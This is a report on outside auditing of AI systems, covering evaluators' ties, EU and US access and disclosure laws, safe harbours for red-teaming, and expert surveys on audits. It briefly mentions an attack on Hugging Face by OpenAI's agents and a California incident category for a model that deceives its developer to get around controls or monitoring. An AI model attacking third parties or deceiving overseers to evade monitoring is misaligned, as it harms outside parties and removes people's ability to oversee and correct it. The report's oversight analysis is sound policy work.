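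Companies could start publishing these grades now. For example, Anthropic had Claude review millions of transcripts of Claude's own tests. That review would have scored at most 1 both for whom the reviewer answered to and for its tools.

### The dispute over evaluators' ties

Formal grades don't account for personal relationships or shared beliefs, both of which became an issue in September 2026. Curi reports that critics singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to AI companies and to effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members think AI could cause a catastrophe. Some White House officials and AI executives also thought existing evaluation groups were too close to the leading companies.

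One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. METR said that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said the research community has always been small and people who have worked at the companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

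METR's point about timing is a fair answer for the investigation itself. But METR has since begun assessing OpenAI again, and it would be sensible to keep that investigator off the work or at least disclose the tie in every report. METR's point about funding is also incomplete, because it accepted free API credits for the investigation.

The two complaints suggest opposite biases. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe might exaggerate the danger, while someone with friends at the company might play it down. METR's October review fits neither pattern well, since METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but sharply criticised the company's argument. One review can't settle the matter, but critics can judge evaluators better by their published reasoning than by their friendships. Appointing only people with no ties at all would exclude much of the available expertise. A mixed team, with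 a lead auditor from outside the field, might be more widely trusted.

### Depth of access and distance from the company

People who work inside a company for long enough learn things they would otherwise miss, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did on their last visit. But familiarity also makes auditors lenient. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that auditors were easier on firms they had inspected before. Replacing auditors regularly could limit this, but the evidence on rotation is mixed, partly because each new auditor has to learn the company's systems from scratch.

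Paying auditors from a central fund would not make them fully independent of the company they audit. Anderljung and colleagues point out that whoever controls access can in practice veto an audit, so even an evaluator with its own money has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. A journalist who tests the public app doesn't need the company's goodwill but can't see the logs.

The company could weaken this link by letting someone else decide whom to admit. A regulator or standards board could appoint clinicians and data analysts to read the companion chatbot's crisis conversations on its maker's premises for a fixed term. Their confidentiality agreement should be public, as Manheim and colleagues recommend, so that readers know what the team may not disclose. Charities and journalists would keep testing the app without asking permission. If they found a kind of harmful reply that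 the appointed team had not reported, the regulator or board could ask why and, if necessary, replace the team. Few companies are likely to volunteer, because they would lose much of their control over all four decisions that Anderljung and colleagues list.

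## What access does the law require or protect?

As of December 2026, the law leaves most of these decisions to companies. The European Union (EU) will soon require a yearly independent audit of ChatGPT and let outside researchers request data about it. The main US laws on advanced AI and companion chatbots require companies to publish or file reports, but don't give outside auditors any right of access.

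### Who has to accept an audit

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which places it in this group. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to take on the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and users' mental well-being. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service in this group.

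Article 37 of the DSA requires each of these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the company has to provide the relevant data and access to its premises. The European Commission's detailed rules allow audit evidence to include databases, interviews and the auditor's own tests, so an auditor could ask for conversation logs. But OpenAI will choose the auditor, and the audit will test whether OpenAI has met its legal duties. An auditor could therefore approve OpenAI's assessment of the risk of harmful replies to users in crisis without estimating how often such replies occur. The first audit report will probably not be public before 2028.

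It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the audit has to cover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function each month are only part of its user base, and that an ordinary chat may not search the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate the functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess anyway.

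Before the decision, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it answers from its training alone, because it meets the same need for information. Their argument fits the EU's aim of regulating services by what they do, not by the technology behind them. However, the DSA requires a search engine to cover "in principle, all websites", and a model that opens no website fits that definition poorly. In conversations with someone in crisis, the model may often answer without opening one.

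The EU's AI Act covers the models that conversational systems run on. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to test them and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms. The requirement to bring in outside testers comes from a code of practice, not from the Act itself. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta has refused.

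Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, signatories have qualified outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks before its release. The evaluators should get adequate time (the code's example is 20 business days) and, where appropriate, access to the model's activations, gradients and training data. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if it searches early for a qualified evaluator and finds none. In the second case, it has to allow for the added uncertainty. That exception could apply often, because the field has only a few hundred specialists.

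The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to meet these obligations. The chapter applies to models, not finished products, so the evaluators would have no reason to examine the broadband company's system prompt. They might test whether a model can manipulate people, since harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory has to assess, but those four risks don't include handling a crisis badly.

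American lawmakers have considered compulsory audits and then dropped them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the state's companion-chatbot bill, SB 243, included regular third-party audits with published summaries. The enacted law requires neither. Legislators also removed yearly third-party audits from earlier drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both cover developers of the most advanced models.

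Three US measures on AI evaluation are still proposals. In Congress, the VET AI Act would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside assessors. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a government testing programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this draft would not require evaluators to have a licence and that safety advocates consider it weaker than the main bill before Congress.

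### What regulators can see

European regulators have stronger powers than any auditor a company invites. According to the European Commission's current text of *Article 92* of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance if the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this and can fine a developer that refuses access. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026.

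*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the European Commission may request, including the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This is close to the "employee-like access" that Altman promised, but a developer cannot narrow it by negotiation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This would protect their test prompts, which usually pass through the developer's servers.

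When appointing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This could make Apollo Research and Transluce harder to appoint, since both have agreements with OpenAI, but it does not automatically exclude them. The experts must also keep business secrets confidential, so the public may see little of their evidence.

*Art. 40 DSA* separately lets the European Commission or the regulator in a company's home country demand any data, including users' data, that they need to check compliance with the EU's Digital Services Act. ChatGPT's home regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. From January 2027, either body could probably demand a sample of crisis conversations, at least those in which ChatGPT searched the web.

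In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but about ten days into June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The government may therefore have more leverage than a voluntary framework would give it, but it hasn't given outside auditors any of this pre-release access. Officials were still withholding details of the framework in early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

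The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can compel companies to produce documents. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was investigating possible violations by Anthropic and OpenAI and had reportedly asked for records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. In 2025, the FTC had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.

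The FTC could use these powers to obtain evidence that an auditor of the companion chatbot would want, such as internal test results and records of known failures. However, the FTC investigates possible breaches of the law and does not certify that a product is safe. Unless it sues or publishes a report, outsiders may never learn what it found.

### What companies have to report

SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, has been in force since January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how third parties were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services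 regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

Developers have to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, normally within 15 days. The definition covers only four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
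- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is a narrow category, covering a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons assistance or an autonomous cyberattack.

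If the companion chatbot encouraged a user to attempt suicide and the user died, the death would almost certainly not be reportable under SB 53, because it would involve no stolen weights or loss of control of the model, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. Even the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably qualify only under the fourth heading, and only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that met the test. An auditor who relied on these reports would miss most of what goes wrong in ordinary conversations.

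Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but gives them 72 hours to report. Neither state's law gives outside researchers access to the records behind a report.

California's companion-chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires operators to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It excludes bots used only for customer service, so it does not cover the broadband company's chatbot.

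From 1 July 2027, operators will report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they follow. The count will be hard to interpret because the report won't include the number of users who expressed suicidal thoughts, so nobody can calculate what share received a referral. If one company reports 50,000 referrals and another 10,000, the first may have more users in crisis or may be better at noticing them. The earlier bill would have required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up. The enacted law still requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but limits the report to the referral count and the protocols.

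People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Such a lawsuit might lead to disclosure of the relevant chats, as the copyright case against OpenAI did on a far larger scale. A research team that has not been injured cannot bring one.

### Testing without permission

Journalists and academics who test the public app need no right of access, but the company may object to how they do it. The most common risk is breaching the terms of service, which often restrict benchmarking. A company would probably struggle to show that an audit caused it much financial loss, but it can close the auditor's account without going to court. The image-generation company Midjourney, for example, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its system reproduced scenes from films.

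Criminal law is a smaller risk for someone who only types messages into a chatbot. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In 2020, a federal court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that researchers using fake accounts to test for discrimination would not violate the Act merely by breaking a website's terms. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. An auditor who bypasses a login or reaches another user's data faces a much greater criminal risk.

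Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy against charging people for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing for security flaws, and it is doubtful that harmful advice to someone in crisis counts as one. It also does not stop companies from suing. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected posts for its research. The group had to defend itself in court before a judge dismissed the case in 2024.

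US copyright law also forbids bypassing technical measures, which might include software filters, that control access to protected works. Researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems for bias and similar faults. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against it, largely because it found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms, not from this part of the law. That reasoning is reassuring for auditors who only write prompts, but it gives them no firm protection.

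*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two commitments to researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to take legal action over good-faith safety research that follows published rules for disclosing faults. Under a technical safe harbour, they would also protect these researchers from account suspension, because a promise not to sue is of little use to a researcher who has lost their account. A company could let a university or another trusted body decide who qualifies, or offer an independent appeal after a ban.

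Companies may worry that malicious users will pose as researchers. The safe harbour proposal partly addresses this by protecting only people who follow the rules and by letting someone other than the company vouch for them. But a company's promise does not bind prosecutors or other businesses whose data the test exposes. A safe harbour also gives no access to logs or weights, so it mainly helps with black-box audits.

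Longpre and colleagues found that companies' promises at the time mostly covered conventional security research. OpenAI and Cohere had gone further, though the scope of the protection they offered was ambiguous. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise that companies can adopt for good-faith AI research.

The most detailed commitment by leading developers is in the EU's code of practice. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. This includes access to the versions with the fewest safeguards and to any reasoning the models write out. Signatories also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for tests or published findings, provided that evaluators meet conditions such as not disrupting the service or misusing private data. A signatory cannot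 normally delay publication for more than 30 business days.

The provision covers both halves of the safe-harbour proposal, but perhaps not for everyone. The developer publishes the criteria for choosing which evaluators receive access, and the promise of protection appears in the same provision, so a journalist who tests the app without applying might not be protected. The provision also concerns systemic risks, so an auditor who checks whether a chatbot misquotes cancellation terms could not safely rely on it.

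### A university asks for 10,000 conversations

Suppose a university team wants 10,000 de-identified conversations from a popular chatbot to study how it responds to people in distress. The table shows whether each rule would require the company to provide the conversations.

| Rule | Who receives information | Would it compel disclosure to the team? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: DSA researcher access | Researchers whom a regulator has approved | Possibly, for ChatGPT from January 2027 |
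| EU: DSA audits and regulators' powers | The company's auditor; the Commission and the Irish regulator | No |
| EU: AI Act and code of practice | The AI Office and its experts; evaluators whom developers admit | No; the team might get access to a model, but not to logs |
| California: SB 53 | The public and a state office | No; it requires reports and summaries |
| California: SB 243 | A state office, which publishes the data | No; the report contains no conversations |
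| New York: RAISE Act | The public and the state | No; it requires safety plans and incident reports |
| US federal: voluntary framework | The government | No; it concerns models before release |
| US federal: FTC demands | The FTC | No |

The team's best chance is therefore Article 40(4) of the DSA, even if the team works in the United States. The rules provide for data transfers outside the EU, so an American university could probably apply, as long as it studies risks within the EU. The detailed rules date from 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this kind of access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

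The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, declare their independence from relevant commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to publish their results free of charge. They must also explain why they need the data and how they will protect it. The regulator then has 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a formal request, although it can extend this deadline.

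The regulation's examples of data that researchers can request include individual users' engagement histories and records of content moderation, but not chatbot conversations. The list is open to change. A request for conversations therefore seems legitimate, but nobody can be sure until a regulator approves one. The team would have the strongest case for requesting conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web. Those may be the least useful for its purpose, since a person confiding in a chatbot over several months may rarely trigger a search.

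The regulator will also ask whether the amount of data is necessary and proportionate. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* repeats this requirement for applications in Ireland. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would show what share concern mental health to within about one percentage point. But if only 1 in 100,000 contains a harmful crisis reply, the team would have less than a 10% chance of finding even one.

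The team should instead request 10,000 conversations that the company's classifier has marked as crises, together with a description of the classifier. If 1 in 1,000 of these contains a harmful reply, the team can expect about ten cases. Ten cases would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. That is precise enough to detect a serious problem, but not to confirm a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The result would also leave out crises that the classifier missed.

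EU privacy law would still cover the conversations after names were removed, because the remaining text could identify people. The team needs a legal basis for handling personal data, including health data. OpenAI could not refuse an approved request simply by citing privacy law, because the regulation treats such a request as a legal obligation to provide the data. The regulator can instead require the team to read the conversations in a secure computing environment, without taking copies. OpenAI may restrict the team's choice of analysis software only if the request allows it to.

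If OpenAI did not have the data, or if disclosure would create significant security or confidentiality problems, it could ask the regulator to change the request. Commercial interests can justify stricter conditions, but they do not automatically justify refusal. If OpenAI objected and then used the full time allowed for mediation, the process could take about 33 weeks from the application, even without an extension. OpenAI would have to pay for the mediation, and the regulator would not have to accept the outcome.

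Under the regulation, encryption is a possible reason why a company cannot provide data. OpenAI's plan to encrypt users' messages could therefore leave the team with nothing to request, however strong its case.

Article 40(12) gives researchers at non-profit groups as well as universities a faster route, but only to data that is publicly accessible on the service. This might include chats that users have chosen to publish, but not private ones. The Commission can fine companies for obstructing this access, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for restricting researchers' access to public data.

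Even the DSA would probably not help the team get conversations from a smaller companion app, because its researcher-access rules apply only to services that the Commission has designated as very large. An app with two million European users could give harmful replies to people in crisis at a far higher rate than ChatGPT and still be free to refuse access. The team would have to persuade the company to cooperate or ask users to donate their chats.

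## How useful, feasible and likely do experts think audits are?

Legislators in California and New York dropped compulsory audits from their AI bills, although researchers had already found near-unanimous support among experts for third-party audits. These facts can be consistent, because someone who favours an audit may still doubt that it would do much good, that anyone could do it properly, or that companies would accept it.

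Suppose someone proposes that the maker of the companion chatbot let an outside auditor read a random sample of crisis conversations. Experts could disagree about four things:

- whether the audit is desirable, all things considered
- whether it would be effective, meaning that it would reduce the number of harmful replies
- whether it is technically feasible, meaning that an auditor could carry it out with existing methods
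- whether it is likely, meaning that the company or a law will bring it about by a given date

A privacy campaigner might expect an audit to reduce harm and still oppose it, because strangers would read people's most private messages. A clinician might want the audit and know how to do it, but think it unlikely to happen because the company has little reason to agree.

Confusing how useful an audit would be with how feasible or likely it is can make it look far more useful than experts expect. Suppose experts think that a good audit would prevent 40% of harmful replies, that there is a 30% chance the company will accept an audit within two years, and that half of accepted audits are good. If bad audits prevent nothing, the expected reduction is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, so someone who saw only the 40% figure would overestimate the benefit almost sevenfold.

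### Near-unanimous support in 2023

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked only about desirability. They sent 92 experts a list of 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, and received 51 responses in April and May 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. AGI labs are companies that aim to build it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, or do similar research.

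One statement was that these companies should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models. Forty-three respondents strongly agreed, seven somewhat agreed and one somewhat disagreed, so 98% agreed. Even if all 41 experts who didn't respond had disagreed, 54% of those invited would have supported audits.

However, the respondents agreed with almost every statement. On average, 85% supported a statement, and six other practices also reached 98%. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. The statement on audits doesn't specify what the auditor would see, who would pay or when audits would happen. Some respondents may have been thinking of the following year and others of a time when AGI was close.

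Comparing the statements with one another is therefore more informative than the 98% figure. The table gives each statement's average agreement on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| What the companies should do | All | AI companies | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party model audits | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Publish results of external scrutiny | 1.42 | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
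| Commission third-party governance audits | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.57 | 1.20 |
| Give independent researchers API access to deployed models | 1.22 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Treat internal use of models like external release | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 0.50 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Let researchers from rival labs examine models | 0.72 | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Model audits ranked third among the 50 practices. Support was weaker for several forms of openness, including the API access many outside researchers rely on.

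Across all 50 statements, staff of AI companies agreed more than the other groups, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. This is surprising, since the companies would have to do the work. The three groups agreed about equally with the statement on model audits, so that statement doesn't explain the difference. The groups were small, with 25 people from companies and 13 from each of the others, though the paper's breakdown by statement lists only 11 for each of the smaller groups. The difference between groups was not statistically significant on any single statement.

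The overall difference is less certain than the paper's significance test suggests. The Mann-Whitney test pairs every observation in one group with every observation in the other and counts how often the first is higher. With 25 people in one group and 13 in the other, there are only 325 pairs, so this count, called *U*, can't exceed 325. Schuett and colleagues report a *U* of 325,295 for companies and academia, so they must have compared individual ratings, up to 50 per person. Ratings from the same person are not independent, and treating them as independent makes a chance difference look more significant than it is.

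The differences on single statements may also be due to chance, but they suggest why the groups could agree on audits and still disagree on much else. Company staff were the most supportive of scrutiny by rival labs and the least supportive of notifying a government. In the statement on model audits, the company commissions the audit and so presumably chooses the auditor. Raji and colleagues consider this arrangement little better than an internal audit. Respondents were not asked whether they would still agree if a regulator chose the auditor.

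Schuett and colleagues say they probably favoured experts they already knew when choosing their sample, and they looked mainly for people with a record in AGI safety and governance. Specialists in aviation safety or human-computer interaction might have had more doubts about how such audits would work.

Support for audits was nearly unanimous, but some of the invited experts raised doubts about how to do them at a workshop that 21 people attended while the survey was open. They listed obstacles to agreeing on good practice, including a lack of criteria for model audits, pressure to release products before competitors, and fear that a risk found and disclosed could become evidence in a lawsuit. They also asked how outsiders could examine models without exposing sensitive information, and how to monitor the use of AI systems while respecting users' privacy.

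### Effective and feasible, on favourable assumptions

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Their fields were AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The experts rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce each of four large-scale risks.

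Three of the measures would give outsiders access to a model: third-party audits before deployment, access for vetted researchers, and "advanced" model access for vetted external researchers. The table shows the share of experts who strongly or somewhat agreed that each would work.

| Risk | Third-party audits before deployment | Vetted researcher access | Advanced access for vetted researchers |
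|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical sectors | 79% | 71% | 75% |
| Harm to democratic processes | 62% | 68% | 66% |
| CBRN risks | 87% | 72% | 82% |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | 79% | 76% | 80% |

Audits scored highest against CBRN risks and lowest against harm to democratic processes, the category closest to a chatbot that misinforms voters. In that category, both kinds of researcher access scored slightly higher than audits. The largest gap is only five people, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the experts may have thought that false answers about an election are hard to foresee before voters start asking questions.

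Depending on the risk, 63% to 83% of experts supported a related measure, having outsiders assess how a company tests for dangerous capabilities. Its score was similar to that of audits, although the assessor doesn't have to test the model. METR did something close to this when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, and Transluce will do something close to it at OpenAI.

Respondents could endorse every measure when rating them, so Uuk and colleagues also asked the experts for their preferred combinations of up to ten. More than 40% included third-party audits, making audits one of the three most popular choices. These selections are better evidence of priority than the ratings, but they also indicate that some experts who thought audits would work did not choose them.

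These percentages are shares of experts and don't measure how much audits would reduce risk. The 87% who expected audits to reduce CBRN risks could each have expected only a tiny reduction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains forecasts that come closer to measuring the size of the effect. Experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as usual. With "pragmatic mitigations", they put only five risks above 10%. That is a large expected benefit, but it comes from a whole package of measures, and the forecasts don't separate out the contribution of audits.

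Uuk and colleagues found that 98% of the experts considered third-party audits technically feasible, but this figure is weak evidence about audits in practice.

The experts did not rate how feasible each measure was. When asked whether a measure would work, they could answer "not feasible" instead of agreeing or disagreeing, and hardly anyone did so for audits. An expert who thought an audit was barely possible, and only at enormous cost, could not show this in the ratings. By the same standard, at least 91% considered each of the 27 measures feasible, including unlearning, which means making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge. For each of the four risks, no more than half of the same experts agreed that unlearning would reduce it.

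The survey also asked respondents to set aside most of what makes audits hard. They were to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that competent regulators supervised it. The description of the audits also gave auditors "appropriate access". In practice, companies and evaluators spend months negotiating access, and Brundage and colleagues counted only a few hundred full-time specialists. The 98% is best read as a judgement that audits need no scientific breakthrough, which is useful to know, though few people disputed it.

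Finally, only six of the experts (7.9%) came from industry. Company engineers know best how long it takes to build a secure research API or to remove personal details from millions of chats. Even if the six had been a random sample of industry experts and had all considered audits feasible, the share of all industry experts who held that view could have been as low as 61% at 95% confidence, because 0.61⁶ is about 5%.

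Three of the survey's six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation. This doesn't invalidate the ratings, but a survey run jointly with companies might have included different measures and tougher questions about cost.

Feasibility also depends on which audit is meant. An auditor with a browser can check whether the broadband company's chatbot misquotes a fee. Estimating the rate of a very rare harm can take millions of real conversations. An auditor can do this with the company's logs and a good filter, but not without the logs, whatever the budget. An expert could therefore reasonably call third-party audits feasible or infeasible, depending on which of these audits they have in mind.

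### Desirable but improbable

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi to ask European experts to rate desirability and probability separately. A Policy Delphi gives a panel several rounds of questionnaires, and shows them the group's answers between rounds, to bring out disagreement about what governments should do. A conventional Delphi study uses similar rounds in the hope that opinions converge.

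The researchers invited 203 people, and 29 took part in one or both rounds between April and June 2024. Most were academics, policymakers, or staff of think tanks and non-governmental organisations. Two participants in the first round and one in the second came from industry. New people could join for the second round, and the researchers did not show the panel the full results of the first, so the rounds were closer to two related surveys than a single discussion.

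The experts often wanted things they did not expect to get. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade at 4.38 on average for desirability but 2.91 for probability. New ways to involve citizens, such as citizen panels, averaged 4.14 and 2.82. Most of the experts (81%) also thought that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and 86% considered this undesirable.

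No published survey item covers audits of chatbots. The closest is one of five AI governance priorities that a panel of experts ranked, which was to guarantee the safety of advanced models "through evaluations and restrictions on model development". It ranked in the middle, but the average ranks of all five were between 2.8 and 3.1, so the panel as a whole had hardly any preference among them. An expert who wanted more evaluations but fewer restrictions would also have struggled to rank this item.

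Eighty per cent of the panel disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation. One respondent, from a think tank or non-governmental organisation, argued that competition makes self-regulation unsuitable, and that companies in the UK had failed to provide early access for testing after promising it. The result is good evidence that the panel did not trust companies to regulate themselves, but only weak evidence that it wanted independent audits or any other particular alternative. The item defined self-regulation as standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice, and the EU's later code of practice commits the leading developers to outside evaluators. Some respondents may have wanted compulsory audits in place of such codes, while others may have cared more about breaking up monopolies.

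The panel's views on enforcement bear more directly on audits. When asked what would keep the EU's AI rules effective as technology changes, 84% considered it important that the authorities have enough resources, the highest score of any factor. But they rated the probability that the EU's AI Office would become a powerful, well-resourced enforcer within five years at 3.23, barely above neutral. Uuk and colleagues, who surveyed a different panel in the same year, had told their respondents to assume competent regulators, which this panel considered important but far from certain.

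### Where the groups part ways

*Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed people with some connection to algorithmic auditing. It identified 438 such people at 189 organisations and received 152 responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit. Twelve described themselves as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party, though respondents could choose more than one role. The others were mostly researchers and advocates, and only three were regulators.

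Such small groups make comparisons unreliable. If eight of the 11 third-party auditors supported a proposal, the 95% confidence interval for support among all third-party auditors would run from 39% to 94%, even if the 11 were a random sample. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and its auditors had mainly examined systems used in areas like hiring, social media, insurance and credit. Decisions in those areas are often easier to classify as right or wrong than a long conversation.

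Based on the survey and ten interviews, the researchers recommended requiring companies that own or operate AI systems to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards. They also wanted auditors to disclose key findings for peer review and involve the people most likely to be harmed, and they proposed evaluating and perhaps accrediting auditors. They describe these recommendations as areas of emerging agreement, but practitioners still disagreed about what an audit should include, and some preferred impact assessments or red teaming. One interviewee, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, said AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point".

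Two disputes over the oversight of AI and automated decisions were mostly about control. The campaign group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and civil society groups together, in 2020 because it felt civil society's role there was shrinking. Members of New York City's task force on automated decisions publicly criticised the city's 2019 report as weak and said it did not reflect a consensus. In both cases, the parties could have agreed that outside scrutiny is good and still disagreed about who should direct it.

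These few episodes don't measure expert opinion, but they are consistent with the 2023 survey, in which company staff and academics gave similar answers on model audits but apparently differed more on involving the state. They are also consistent with *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), in which 166 experts rated 98 statements between August and October 2024. A threshold here is a level of risk or capability that triggers some action, such as further scrutiny or a pause in development. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but they were divided on how to set them and on what role the amount of computing power used in training should play.

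An auditor needs such a threshold to reach a verdict. The maker of the companion chatbot set its own limit of one harmful reply in 1,000 crisis conversations. If the experts' view of thresholds also applies to consumer products, most would probably want clinicians, users and regulators to help decide whether that limit is strict enough.

The table compares the four surveys that bear most directly on audits.

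| Survey | Sample | Question | Differences between groups | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Audits the Auditors?* | 152 people connected with algorithmic auditing, 56 of whom had done an audit | How people audit, what stands in the way and what policy should change | Hard to measure, with only 11 third-party auditors | Predates ChatGPT; mostly US and European respondents |
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 experts, 2023 | Desirability of 50 practices | Company staff agreed more overall, but not on model audits | Abstract statements; many respondents known to the researchers |
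| Uuk and colleagues | 76 experts, 2024 | Effectiveness of 27 measures, with an option to call one infeasible | Only six people from industry | Assumed a legal duty, good execution and competent regulators |
| Ojanen and colleagues | 29 European experts, 2024 | Desirability and probability of policies | At most two people from industry per round | No item on chatbot audits; 14% of those invited took part |

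### Expectations and the access granted in late 2026

None of these surveys included a question about how likely companies were to give auditors access, so they produced no forecast to check against the events of 2026. The experts' other answers can still be compared with what has happened since.

The experts were right that audits are feasible, at least in the simplest sense. Outsiders have worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate an incident, and METR has assessed Anthropic from the inside. But these cases involved small teams at two of the richest AI companies, and the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of free credits, so they don't show that auditors could do the same for every companion app.

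Surveys from 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence of what the same experts would prioritize today. In 2023, treating a company's internal use of models like an external release ranked 45th of the 50 practices, but it is now one of the embedded evaluators' main concerns.

In the 2023 survey, 90 per cent of those who answered agreed that companies should publish the results of external scrutiny, unless this would unduly reveal proprietary information or create significant risk. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in November 2026. A respondent who agreed with the survey statement could therefore regard those redactions either as proper or as the kind of withholding that publication was meant to prevent.

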